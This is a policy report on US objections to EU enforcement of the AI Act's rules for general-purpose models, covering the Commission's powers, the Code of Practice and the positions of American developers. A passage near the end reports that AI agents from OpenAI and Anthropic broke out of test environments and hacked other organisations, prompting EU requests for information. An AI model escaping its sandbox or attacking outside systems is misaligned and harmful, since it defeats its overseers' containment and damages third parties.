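# US political pressure on EU enforcement of AI rules against American developers

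## The EU rules, the companies they reach and the Commission's powers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to evaluate these models, order changes to them and fine their developers. Most of the largest developers are American. The US administration and some American companies argue that the rules burden US firms unfairly, and the administration has tied EU digital regulation to tariffs and trade talks.

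The rules for general-purpose models were a late addition to the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only applications of AI. The public launch of ChatGPT in 2022 persuaded policymakers to cover the underlying technology too, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, attributes the new chapter to the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The final text appeared in July 2024. Parliament and Council amended it in May 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider package to simplify EU digital laws. The amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or credit assessment, but the National Law Review notes that the provisions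 on general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

### Duties of every provider

The Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and keep it current;
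- give the companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders keep their works out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

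The training summary is the only one of these documents that companies have to publish. They have to hand over the technical documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and confidentiality rules then protect any trade secrets it contains.

Open-source developers have fewer obligations. A provider that releases a model under a free licence, and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on its architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Models that carry systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, even if they are open-source.

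### Models with systemic risk

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The legal definition ties it to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and to effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

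Providers of these models have four obligations in addition to those in Article 53. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, reproduces them in *Article 55*, a page of its online guide to the Act. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

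In most cases, the amount of computation used in training decides whether a model counts as having high-impact capabilities. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, the Act presumes that a model has them when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip performing a million billion of these every second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would take less than twelve days.

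A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Article 52 lets the provider argue at that point that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. According to the Commission's guidance, the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools.

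The figure of 10^25 remains in the Commission's edition of the Act, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when the state of the art requires it. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note that the news service MLex saw and that LexisNexis summarised in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are not at the frontier,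 so the heaviest duties fall on more companies and the AI Office has more models to watch.

### Developers outside the EU, and the dates

The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. The Future of Life Institute notes that this includes a company that builds the model into its own product and sells that product in the EU. A Californian developer that offers its chatbot to customers in Germany therefore has the same duties for the underlying model as Mistral AI has in Paris and, being based outside the EU, must normally also appoint a representative there. It is less certain whether the rules cover models that reach Europe only inside another company's product, or models that a developer keeps for internal use.

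The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not compel providers to comply or fine them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Commission's powers

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these duties, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National regulators cannot fine a provider for breaching them. The powers, in the order in which the Act sets them out, are these:

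1. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may send a request for information, a formal demand for the provider's documentation or for anything else it needs to judge compliance.
2. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to the source code.
3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures from the provider, from ordinary compliance and risk mitigation up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
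4. Under *Article 101*, the Commission may impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Because the higher figure applies, the percentage sets the maximum fine once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A provider with worldwide sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, even if it earned only a small part of that in Europe. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

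The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient, though it may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states. The Commission can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such test for withdrawing or recalling a model, the most drastic measure it lists. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as every measure must be.

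Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. Once a fine is imposed, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights that companies already have under EU product law. More detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute summarises in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover matters such as the selection of outside experts, a company's access to the file and time limits for fines. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers did.

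Others can prompt the Commission to act but cannot act in its place. A national market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers where this would help the authority's own work. Companies that build on a model, known as downstream providers, may complain that the model's provider has broken the rules, and the AI Office opened a channel for these complaints (European Commission, 2026) shortly before enforcement began. The scientific panel may issue an alert about a model, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

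In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It had held such dialogues since 2025 and expected, if anything, to intensify them, but the formal stage came within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

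### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in broad terms and does not specify, for instance, what a good adversarial test looks like. The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of every provider, while its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

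The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. The American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed none of it, a conspicuous absence among the leading Western developers. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. The total has changed since the Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) counted about 26.

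Companies may lawfully refuse to sign the code, but their duties stay the same. A company that does not sign must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Signing has practical advantages, because the Commission has promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

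Signing the code of practice does not oblige the Commission to presume that a company complies with the rules. Only following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would do that. In October 2026 the European Parliament's researchers noted that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

### The AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

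American critics of "EU digital rules" often conflate the AI Act with two older laws, both from 2022. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, restricts practices such as favouring one's own services in search results. It applies to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Digital Services Act, which covers online content, requires platforms to deal with illegal material and explain their moderation decisions. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

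| Law | Subject | Companies with the heaviest duties | Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | Documentation, copyright and safety of models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 3%, or €15 million if higher |
| Digital Markets Act | Competition on large platforms | Designated gatekeepers | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences |
| Digital Services Act | Online content and platform risks | Very large platforms and search engines | 6% |

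The three laws cover different sets of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic come under the model rules because of the models they develop, whether or not they run a large platform. Google has duties under all three laws. The penalties that drew the loudest American protests were imposed under the platform laws, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission will treat a developer that tests its models badly.

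Some of the confusion comes from the laws themselves. The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risks", for risks that arise from very large platforms, and the AI Office enforces certain AI Act rules for AI systems inside those platforms. One product can fall under both laws. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X, Musk's social network, over the chatbot Grok.

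Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had when the Commission sought to fine Google under the Digital Markets Act.

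## The US administration's case against the rules

The Trump administration was criticising the EU's AI rules months before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Its objections appear in a speech by the vice president, a letter from American diplomats, a national AI strategy, the yearly reports of the US Trade Representative and remarks by individual officials. Most of these address EU digital regulation generally and mention the AI Act only briefly, if at all. Between them, officials make four claims: that the rules slow innovation, that they fall mainly on American firms, that they give a foreign regulator a say over technology central to US security and prosperity, and that the Commission uses a voluntary code to impose duties the law does not contain.

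### Innovation

Vice President JD Vance made the innovation argument to heads of government and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: to make American AI the global standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and ensure that workers benefit from its growth.

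Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He asked for a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions, according to Fox Business' *Vance tells world leaders AI must be 'free from ideological bias'*. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he criticized both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as onerous. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's international text.

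Vance cited investment as evidence. In an editorial by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he credited "an open regulatory environment" for American spending on research and development. He said worldwide spending on AI would reach an estimated $700 billion in 2028, with over half probably going to the United States.

The argument assumes that regulation explains the American lead, but these figures cannot show that. When Vance spoke, the AI Act did not yet impose any duties on developers of general-purpose models. Investors may have anticipated the Act, but most of the gap must have had other causes, such as older European laws, more expensive energy or less available capital.

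Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, developed the argument on 17 March 2026 at a dinner of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. In the speech, *Remarks by Andrew Puzder* (2026), he described a "growth hobbling" regulatory state and dismissed the EU's simplification programme, which includes the Digital Omnibus, as inadequate because "the EU needs far fewer regulations, not just simpler ones". He cited European leaders in support, including the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had called the EU "the world champion of regulation".

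But Puzder also attributed the American AI boom to tax relief for capital investment, faster approval of data centres, power lines and chip factories, and plentiful fossil and nuclear energy. His advice to Europe began with cheaper energy, followed by data centres. He referred to AI regulation only once, calling for "an easing of AI and biotech hurdles", and never mentioned the AI Act. By his account, then, the Act can be only one of several constraints on European AI, and probably not the largest.

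In a CNBC interview a few weeks later, which DigiconAsia's *US envoy urges EU to ease tech regulation for AI competitiveness* (2026) dates to 9 April, Puzder argued that Europe could not join the AI economy without data centres, data and American AI hardware. TechSpot quotes him as saying that Europe was imposing "huge fines" on the companies that could supply them.

The administration applies the same reasoning at home. In its AI Action Plan, the national strategy published in July 2025, the White House describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, that sentence refers to American state and federal rules, and the plan would steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome ones.

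Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, launched the Carolina Principles at a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026. The principles urge governments not to create new rules or regulators for AI. Kratsios said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy ...".

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied to him at the same meeting that the two systems reach similar protections by different routes, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). Europe regulates in advance, she argued, while in the United States the rules often come with court cases. She also pointed to hundreds of state laws. Stan cites the example of Meta's recent settlement with 51 attorneys general, which limits teenagers' use of Instagram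 and Facebook. But that case concerns social media, so it is little evidence of whether American courts would make a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Her point about state laws also does not answer the administration, which wants fewer state AI laws.

### The burden on American firms

Vance told the Paris summit that the administration would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American companies (De Ruiter, Euronews, 2025). President Trump had called EU technology regulation "a form of taxation" in January, and a presidential memorandum in February linked such complaints to tariffs.

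Officials usually support the charge of unfairness by pointing to past fines. In an interview on 5 December 2025, quoted in Bloomberg's *US Ambassador Slams EU Tech Rules as Musk’s X Hit With Fine* (2025), Puzder said that "the only substantial meaningful fines that have been imposed so far" had hit American companies. Moments later the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. None of the fines he meant can have come from the AI Act's rules on models, because the Commission could not yet enforce them.

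Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, tied the complaint to the trade deal the EU and the United States reached in July 2025. Five days after the fine on X, he said the deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors". Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reports that he was concerned about how the EU was implementing it. On this reading, singling out American companies would be unfair and would also break a commitment the EU made in the deal.

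Greer's office includes the AI Act in its National Trade Estimate, an annual inventory of foreign trade barriers. The 2025 edition named both the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, and NetChoice (2025), an American technology trade association, welcomed their inclusion. The Office of the US Trade Representative (2026) released the next edition on 31 March 2026, with a statement in which Greer promised to keep addressing "unfair trade practices" but did not mention AI. *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* (St. Louis, 2026), a critical account by a director at the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the AI Act was listed again. The 2026 edition also listed AI policies in five other jurisdictions, mostly efforts to build up local AI industries, such as Japan's subsidies for domestic computing. A listing records that the US government regards a law as a barrier to American exports, and so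 as a proper subject for trade talks, but it does not itself impose a tariff.

The AI Act does not seem to be near the top of the trade office's concerns. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the 2026 report and listed its main digital complaints, including digital services taxes, platform regulation and restrictions on cloud services, but not AI rules (CCIA, 2026). In April 2026 Greer spoke of talks with the Commission, "really for the first time ever", about the Digital Markets Act, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

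The same think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, has published a version of the argument that relies less on the platform fines. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) notes that American companies are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU, so most of the compliance costs and potential fines fall on them, whatever the legislators intended. She argues that these costs could discourage American companies from investing in AI and erode the US lead over China. The conclusion depends on the size of the costs. To affect the race with China, documentation and testing would have to delay a release considerably or be very expensive for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

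In December 2025, Greer's office accused the EU of discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service companies. The EU replied that "our rules apply equally and fairly to all companies", though it was responding to that accusation and not to the reports on trade barriers. Briefly's *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump* reports both statements. A rule can apply equally to every company and still cost American companies the most, so the dispute depends on whether an unequal burden is enough to make a law discriminatory.

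### Security and foreign control

The premise of the security argument comes from the AI Action Plan. In its opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. The introduction, which Chiang reproduces on his website, lists the names of Kratsios, White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. It presents the plan as a "roadmap to victory" in a race for AI and cites Vance's Paris speech in a footnote.

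The plan addresses foreign rules mainly in a section on international governance bodies, a topic covered in the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The section states that too many international efforts have favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and it calls for American diplomats to press for approaches that promote innovation. It lists organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but not the EU. The plan thus expresses a general hostility to foreign AI regulation but requests no specific change from the Commission.

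In his March speech, Puzder said that AI would shape "who wins future conflicts and whose vision of global order prevails". He invited the EU into Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that links allied countries' supplies of energy, minerals, chips and computing power. In June he spoke of an "AI war with China" and warned that if China won, it might use its technological lead to coerce Europe, according to Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026).

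In May, he gave Europeans another reason to rely on Washington in an interview with Gessant and Verdes (2026), *Critical minerals agreement must not remain set of fine promises*. Asked how he would reassure EU governments about Pax Silica, he brought up Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in secure computer systems. He said the United States was working with its partners to prevent the model's use as a weapon, and that Europeans should trust a country that does "take responsibility for AI". This is an argument about who should oversee the models, since it presupposes that some of them are dangerous and that a government should deal with the danger.

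Together, these statements make a serious case. If military strength depends on AI and the lead over China is narrow, a European order that delays an American model could harm the security of both the US and the EU. American officials have mostly not stated this conclusion. Puzder's remarks in June responded to EU plans to favour European suppliers in sensitive public contracts, and in May he was promoting Pax Silica. He was not discussing the AI Office's power to test models or order changes to them on either occasion.

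Hackney, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*, quotes Jack McPherrin, an analyst at the Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian policy group, who wants decisions about American AI to "remain accountable to Americans". The institute also argues that global companies may adopt European standards everywhere to avoid maintaining different versions of their products. A European recall would not remove a model from the United States, but a developer that changed a model to satisfy the AI Office might well give its American customers the same version.

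Whether that would damage American security depends on the change. A delay could set the US back somewhat in a close race, while better protection against model theft, which the Act also requires, would serve American interests as much as European ones.

The Commission has given its plainest answer on foreign control in a dispute over the EU's due diligence law, which makes large companies check for environmental and human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. On 14 August 2026, Puzder complained that the law's "extraterritorial provisions harm American businesses and workers". S&P Global's *US seeks further changes to EU due diligence law* (2026) reports the Commission's position that the EU's rules and its freedom to regulate were not "up for negotiation". This was less than two weeks after the Commission gained its powers over AI models, but neither side applied its argument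 to those powers.

### The Code of Practice

The administration made its most specific objection to the AI rules in April 2025, while independent experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the latest draft, as Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*.

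The letter is not public, and the fullest description comes from people who spoke to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli (2025) for *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. In the letter, the US government called the code "excessively burdensome", raised concerns about the code and the AI Act as a whole, and opposed adopting the code in its current form. It also offered to have its technical experts explain further to EU officials.

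Accounts differ on how much the letter demanded. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reports that the Mission called for the code's withdrawal. The two news organisations that first reported the letter describe a narrower objection, to the draft as it stood. The offer of experts fits the narrower reading, since a government that wanted no code would have little reason to help improve one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting, likewise regarded the letter as helpful suggestions, MLex reports.

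It is uncertain whether the Mission argued that the code went further than the law, since Volpicelli and colleagues attribute that view to unnamed critics. The US Chamber of Commerce had already made the same complaint about the first draft in a December 2024 commentary (Heiber and Torres, 2024). In February 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also promised to make sure that the administration understood "what we experience" in Europe. Such conversations may partly explain why the company's and the government's objections are similar.

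Kratsios went further on 30 July 2025, after the Commission had published the final code and three days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. He said it was "unfortunate" that leading American companies were being forced to sign the code to get access to the EU's large market. He attributed the signatures to last-minute tactics that he said the EU was using because the AI Act itself was proving inadequate. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reports that a former EU policymaker strongly rebutted this assessment.

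Kratsios's complaint rests on the assumption that companies cannot realistically refuse to sign the code. The practical advantages of signing give this some support, since a cautious legal department could easily conclude that signing was the only sensible course. But Meta refused and kept its access to the European market, and xAI signed only in part. Companies that want to sell in the EU must, however, comply with the AI Act. The charge of coercion therefore holds only to the extent that the code requires more than the Act and the alternatives to signing are too burdensome to be practical.

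The Commission confirmed receiving the Mission's letter but did not publicly answer its points. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that it intended to go ahead with the code. The Commission missed its 2 May target for the code, which an AI Office official attributed to requests for a longer consultation. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the same official saw no sign that American companies were "pulling back because of a change in the administration". Officials in charge of the code had good reason to stress the companies' cooperation. Most of the large American developers eventually signed it, but that does not establish whether they did so willingly.

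### Official reactions since August 2026

No US official is known to have commented publicly on the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. Hackney, covering the American response, quotes only Heartland Institute staff. Twelve days after enforcement began, Puzder attacked extraterritorial rules, but he was referring to the due diligence law. On 1 September, the day Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. The principles reject new AI regulation in general, and Kratsios did not present them as a reply to the requests.

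In October the Commission sent more pointed requests about breaches that summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No US official is known to have objected publicly to these questions either.

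This contrasts with the response to penalties under the platform laws. When the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million in April 2025, a spokesman for the White House National Security Council called it "economic extortion" within days, and Greer commented on the fine against X less than a week after it. The simplest explanation is that a request for information places little burden on a company and gives Washington little to attack. The circumstances may also matter, since it is harder to accuse Europe of inventing risks to burden American firms when the systems involved did break into other organisations' computers.

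The US Trade Representative's 2027 report on trade barriers, due by the end of March, will give the administration a formal occasion to comment on the rules. The Trade Representative invited submissions on 14 September. The report will be the first to cover a period in which the Commission could enforce its rules on AI models.

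## What American developers object to, and where they differ

US officials present their criticism of the EU's AI rules as a defence of American companies, but those companies responded differently to the Code of Practice. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign. Their complaints also differ. The companies rarely cite the article they dislike, so the last column of the table lists the provisions on the subject of each complaint.

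| Company | Response to the code | Main complaints | Provisions on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, duties beyond the Act | No particular provision |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | Copyright rules, harm to innovation | Article 53; copyright and transparency chapters |
| Google | Signed | Copyright, slow approvals, trade secrets, evaluation by foreign governments | Articles 53, 91 and 92 |
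| OpenAI | Signed | Copyright opt-outs, complexity for small companies | Article 53 |
| Anthropic | Signed | Risk of inflexible testing methods | Article 55; safety and security chapter |
| Microsoft | Signed | None specific | None |

### Copyright

The most specific complaints concern copyright. The code divides the Act's copyright duty into five measures. One of them, quoted by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), commits signatories to "identify and comply with rights reservations" when their software crawls the web. A signatory that collects web pages for training therefore has to look for notices from publishers who object, and leave their pages out.

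xAI called the copyright provisions a clear "over-reach" when it announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It described other requirements as "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The company thus accepted the chapter on testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft, and rejected those on documentation and copyright. A company that shared the administration's concern about foreign control of advanced models would more likely have done the reverse.

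Google warned in its July 2025 statement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that "departures from EU copyright law" could chill the development of models in Europe. Its complaint is narrower than xAI's because Google accepts existing copyright law and objects only to additions. Kroet reported in May 2025 that publishers and other rights holders also thought the drafts of the code violated EU copyright law, but they wanted stronger protection, so the Commission could hardly have satisfied Google on this point without angering them further.

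In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI objected to the opt-out itself, which lets authors and publishers keep their works out of AI training. It also wanted the administration to stop "less innovative countries" from applying their laws to American developers (Fortune, 2025). Four months later it announced that it would sign a code that includes a chapter on copyright. This does not show that OpenAI had dropped its complaint, because a company can follow a rule while asking its government to get the rule changed.

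US officials have said little about copyright in their public criticism of the AI Act, although the Mission's April 2025 letter may have covered it in more detail.

### Trade secrets and outside evaluation

Google also warned against "requirements that expose trade secrets", but did not name any. The technical documentation is unlikely to expose them, because it stays confidential. The public summary of training content is riskier because competitors can read it, and so are evaluations under Article 92, which can give independent experts access to the source code. Those experts are also bound by confidentiality rules, but each additional person with access makes a leak somewhat more likely.

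Google had proposed a much more radical answer in its March 2025 submission to the White House, asking the administration to establish an international norm under which only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth. The norm would leave in-depth evaluation of Google's Gemini models to the US government and deprive the Commission of one of its main powers over American developers.

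The proposal has some practical appeal because a developer would face one set of deep tests instead of several, and fewer people would handle its most valuable secrets. But European regulators would depend on tests they could neither design nor repeat, run by a government with a strong interest in its own industry's success. If every country followed the norm, the US would also have to rely on China's evaluations of Chinese models, at least where the developer had not published the weights. Google did not repeat the idea in its public statements on signing EU codes in 2025 and 2026.

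Anthropic's submission asked for more government testing in the United States, with strong roles in security evaluation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. Fortune's comparison mentions no request from Anthropic about European rules.

Google's remaining complaint, about "steps that slow approvals", is harder to match to the law, because the AI Act does not require a provider to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Google may have meant the time that testing and documentation add to its own release process, or it may have feared that discussions with the AI Office would become an informal approval stage.

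### Legal uncertainty and duties beyond the Act

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, eight days after the Commission published it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), he said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would throttle the development and deployment of models in Europe, TipRanks reports. Kaplan had already said in February that Meta would not sign an earlier draft.

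Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so his second objection is hard to test. If the code requires more than the Act, refusing to sign is sensible, because a company that does not sign has to do only what the law requires. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a signatory knows which steps the AI Office will accept as proof of compliance, while Meta has to persuade the office that its own methods are adequate.

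If Meta is wrong, it could be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital advertising. At that pace, the maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion. Nothing suggests that the Commission is planning such a fine, but Meta evidently preferred the risk of one to the commitments in the code.

### Why most of the others signed

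Much of the code resembled what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. Anthropic welcomed the code's "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks", documents setting out how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks, and said they built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* cites the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and the testing reports that accompany its major releases. A rule that makes a company's existing practice the common standard costs that company little and may impose higher costs on competitors that test less.

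Anthropic's reservation was about flexibility. It had revised its own policy several times in nearly two years as it learned from applying it, and it noted that different risks need different methods of assessment. It wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to help develop common standards that could change with the technology. The concern is reasonable, since the code may outlast the testing methods of 2025, but the proposal would also give the industry a large part in deciding what counts as adequate testing.

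OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the code. It complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and it asked for simpler compliance for European start-ups. In the same statement, OpenAI described its plans to expand commercially in Europe. It had expressed interest in joining consortiums for the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", was working with Estonia to bring ChatGPT to secondary schools, and offered to help raise national start-up funds. Because OpenAI hopes to sell to European governments, it has good reason to avoid a dispute with the EU over a voluntary code.

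Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, raised no specific objection when Meta refused to sign. He said Microsoft would probably sign but still needed to "read the documents". He told Reuters, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry.

Signing also gives a company some influence over how the Commission applies the code. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code consistently. This may have mattered to Google, which thought the final text was better than the first draft but still feared it would slow AI development in Europe. Google wrote that it was signing in the hope that the code, "as applied", would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, and promised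 to work with the AI Office to keep the code proportionate.

### Where the companies stood in late 2026

The Commission's list of signatories showed the same division in September 2026, more than a year after the code's publication. The companies had also taken positions on a second voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. It supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires companies to mark or label certain AI-generated material. For images, audio and video, signatories attach digitally signed metadata and add a watermark that people cannot see or hear. They must also offer a free tool for detecting the marks.

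About 190 organisations had signed the second code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not xAI. Meta's signature does not reverse its 2025 refusal to sign the first code, since the second code covers the output of AI systems and not the documentation, copyright policy or safety testing of the underlying models. But it suggests that Meta objected to the contents of the first code, not to signing a European code in principle.

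Meta and Google both warned about added complexity when they signed the EU's transparency code, but neither called for the rules to be repealed. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) feared that a growing number of labels would overwhelm users and make regulation more complicated for providers. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) argued that more complexity could contradict the EU's own goals of competitiveness and simplification.

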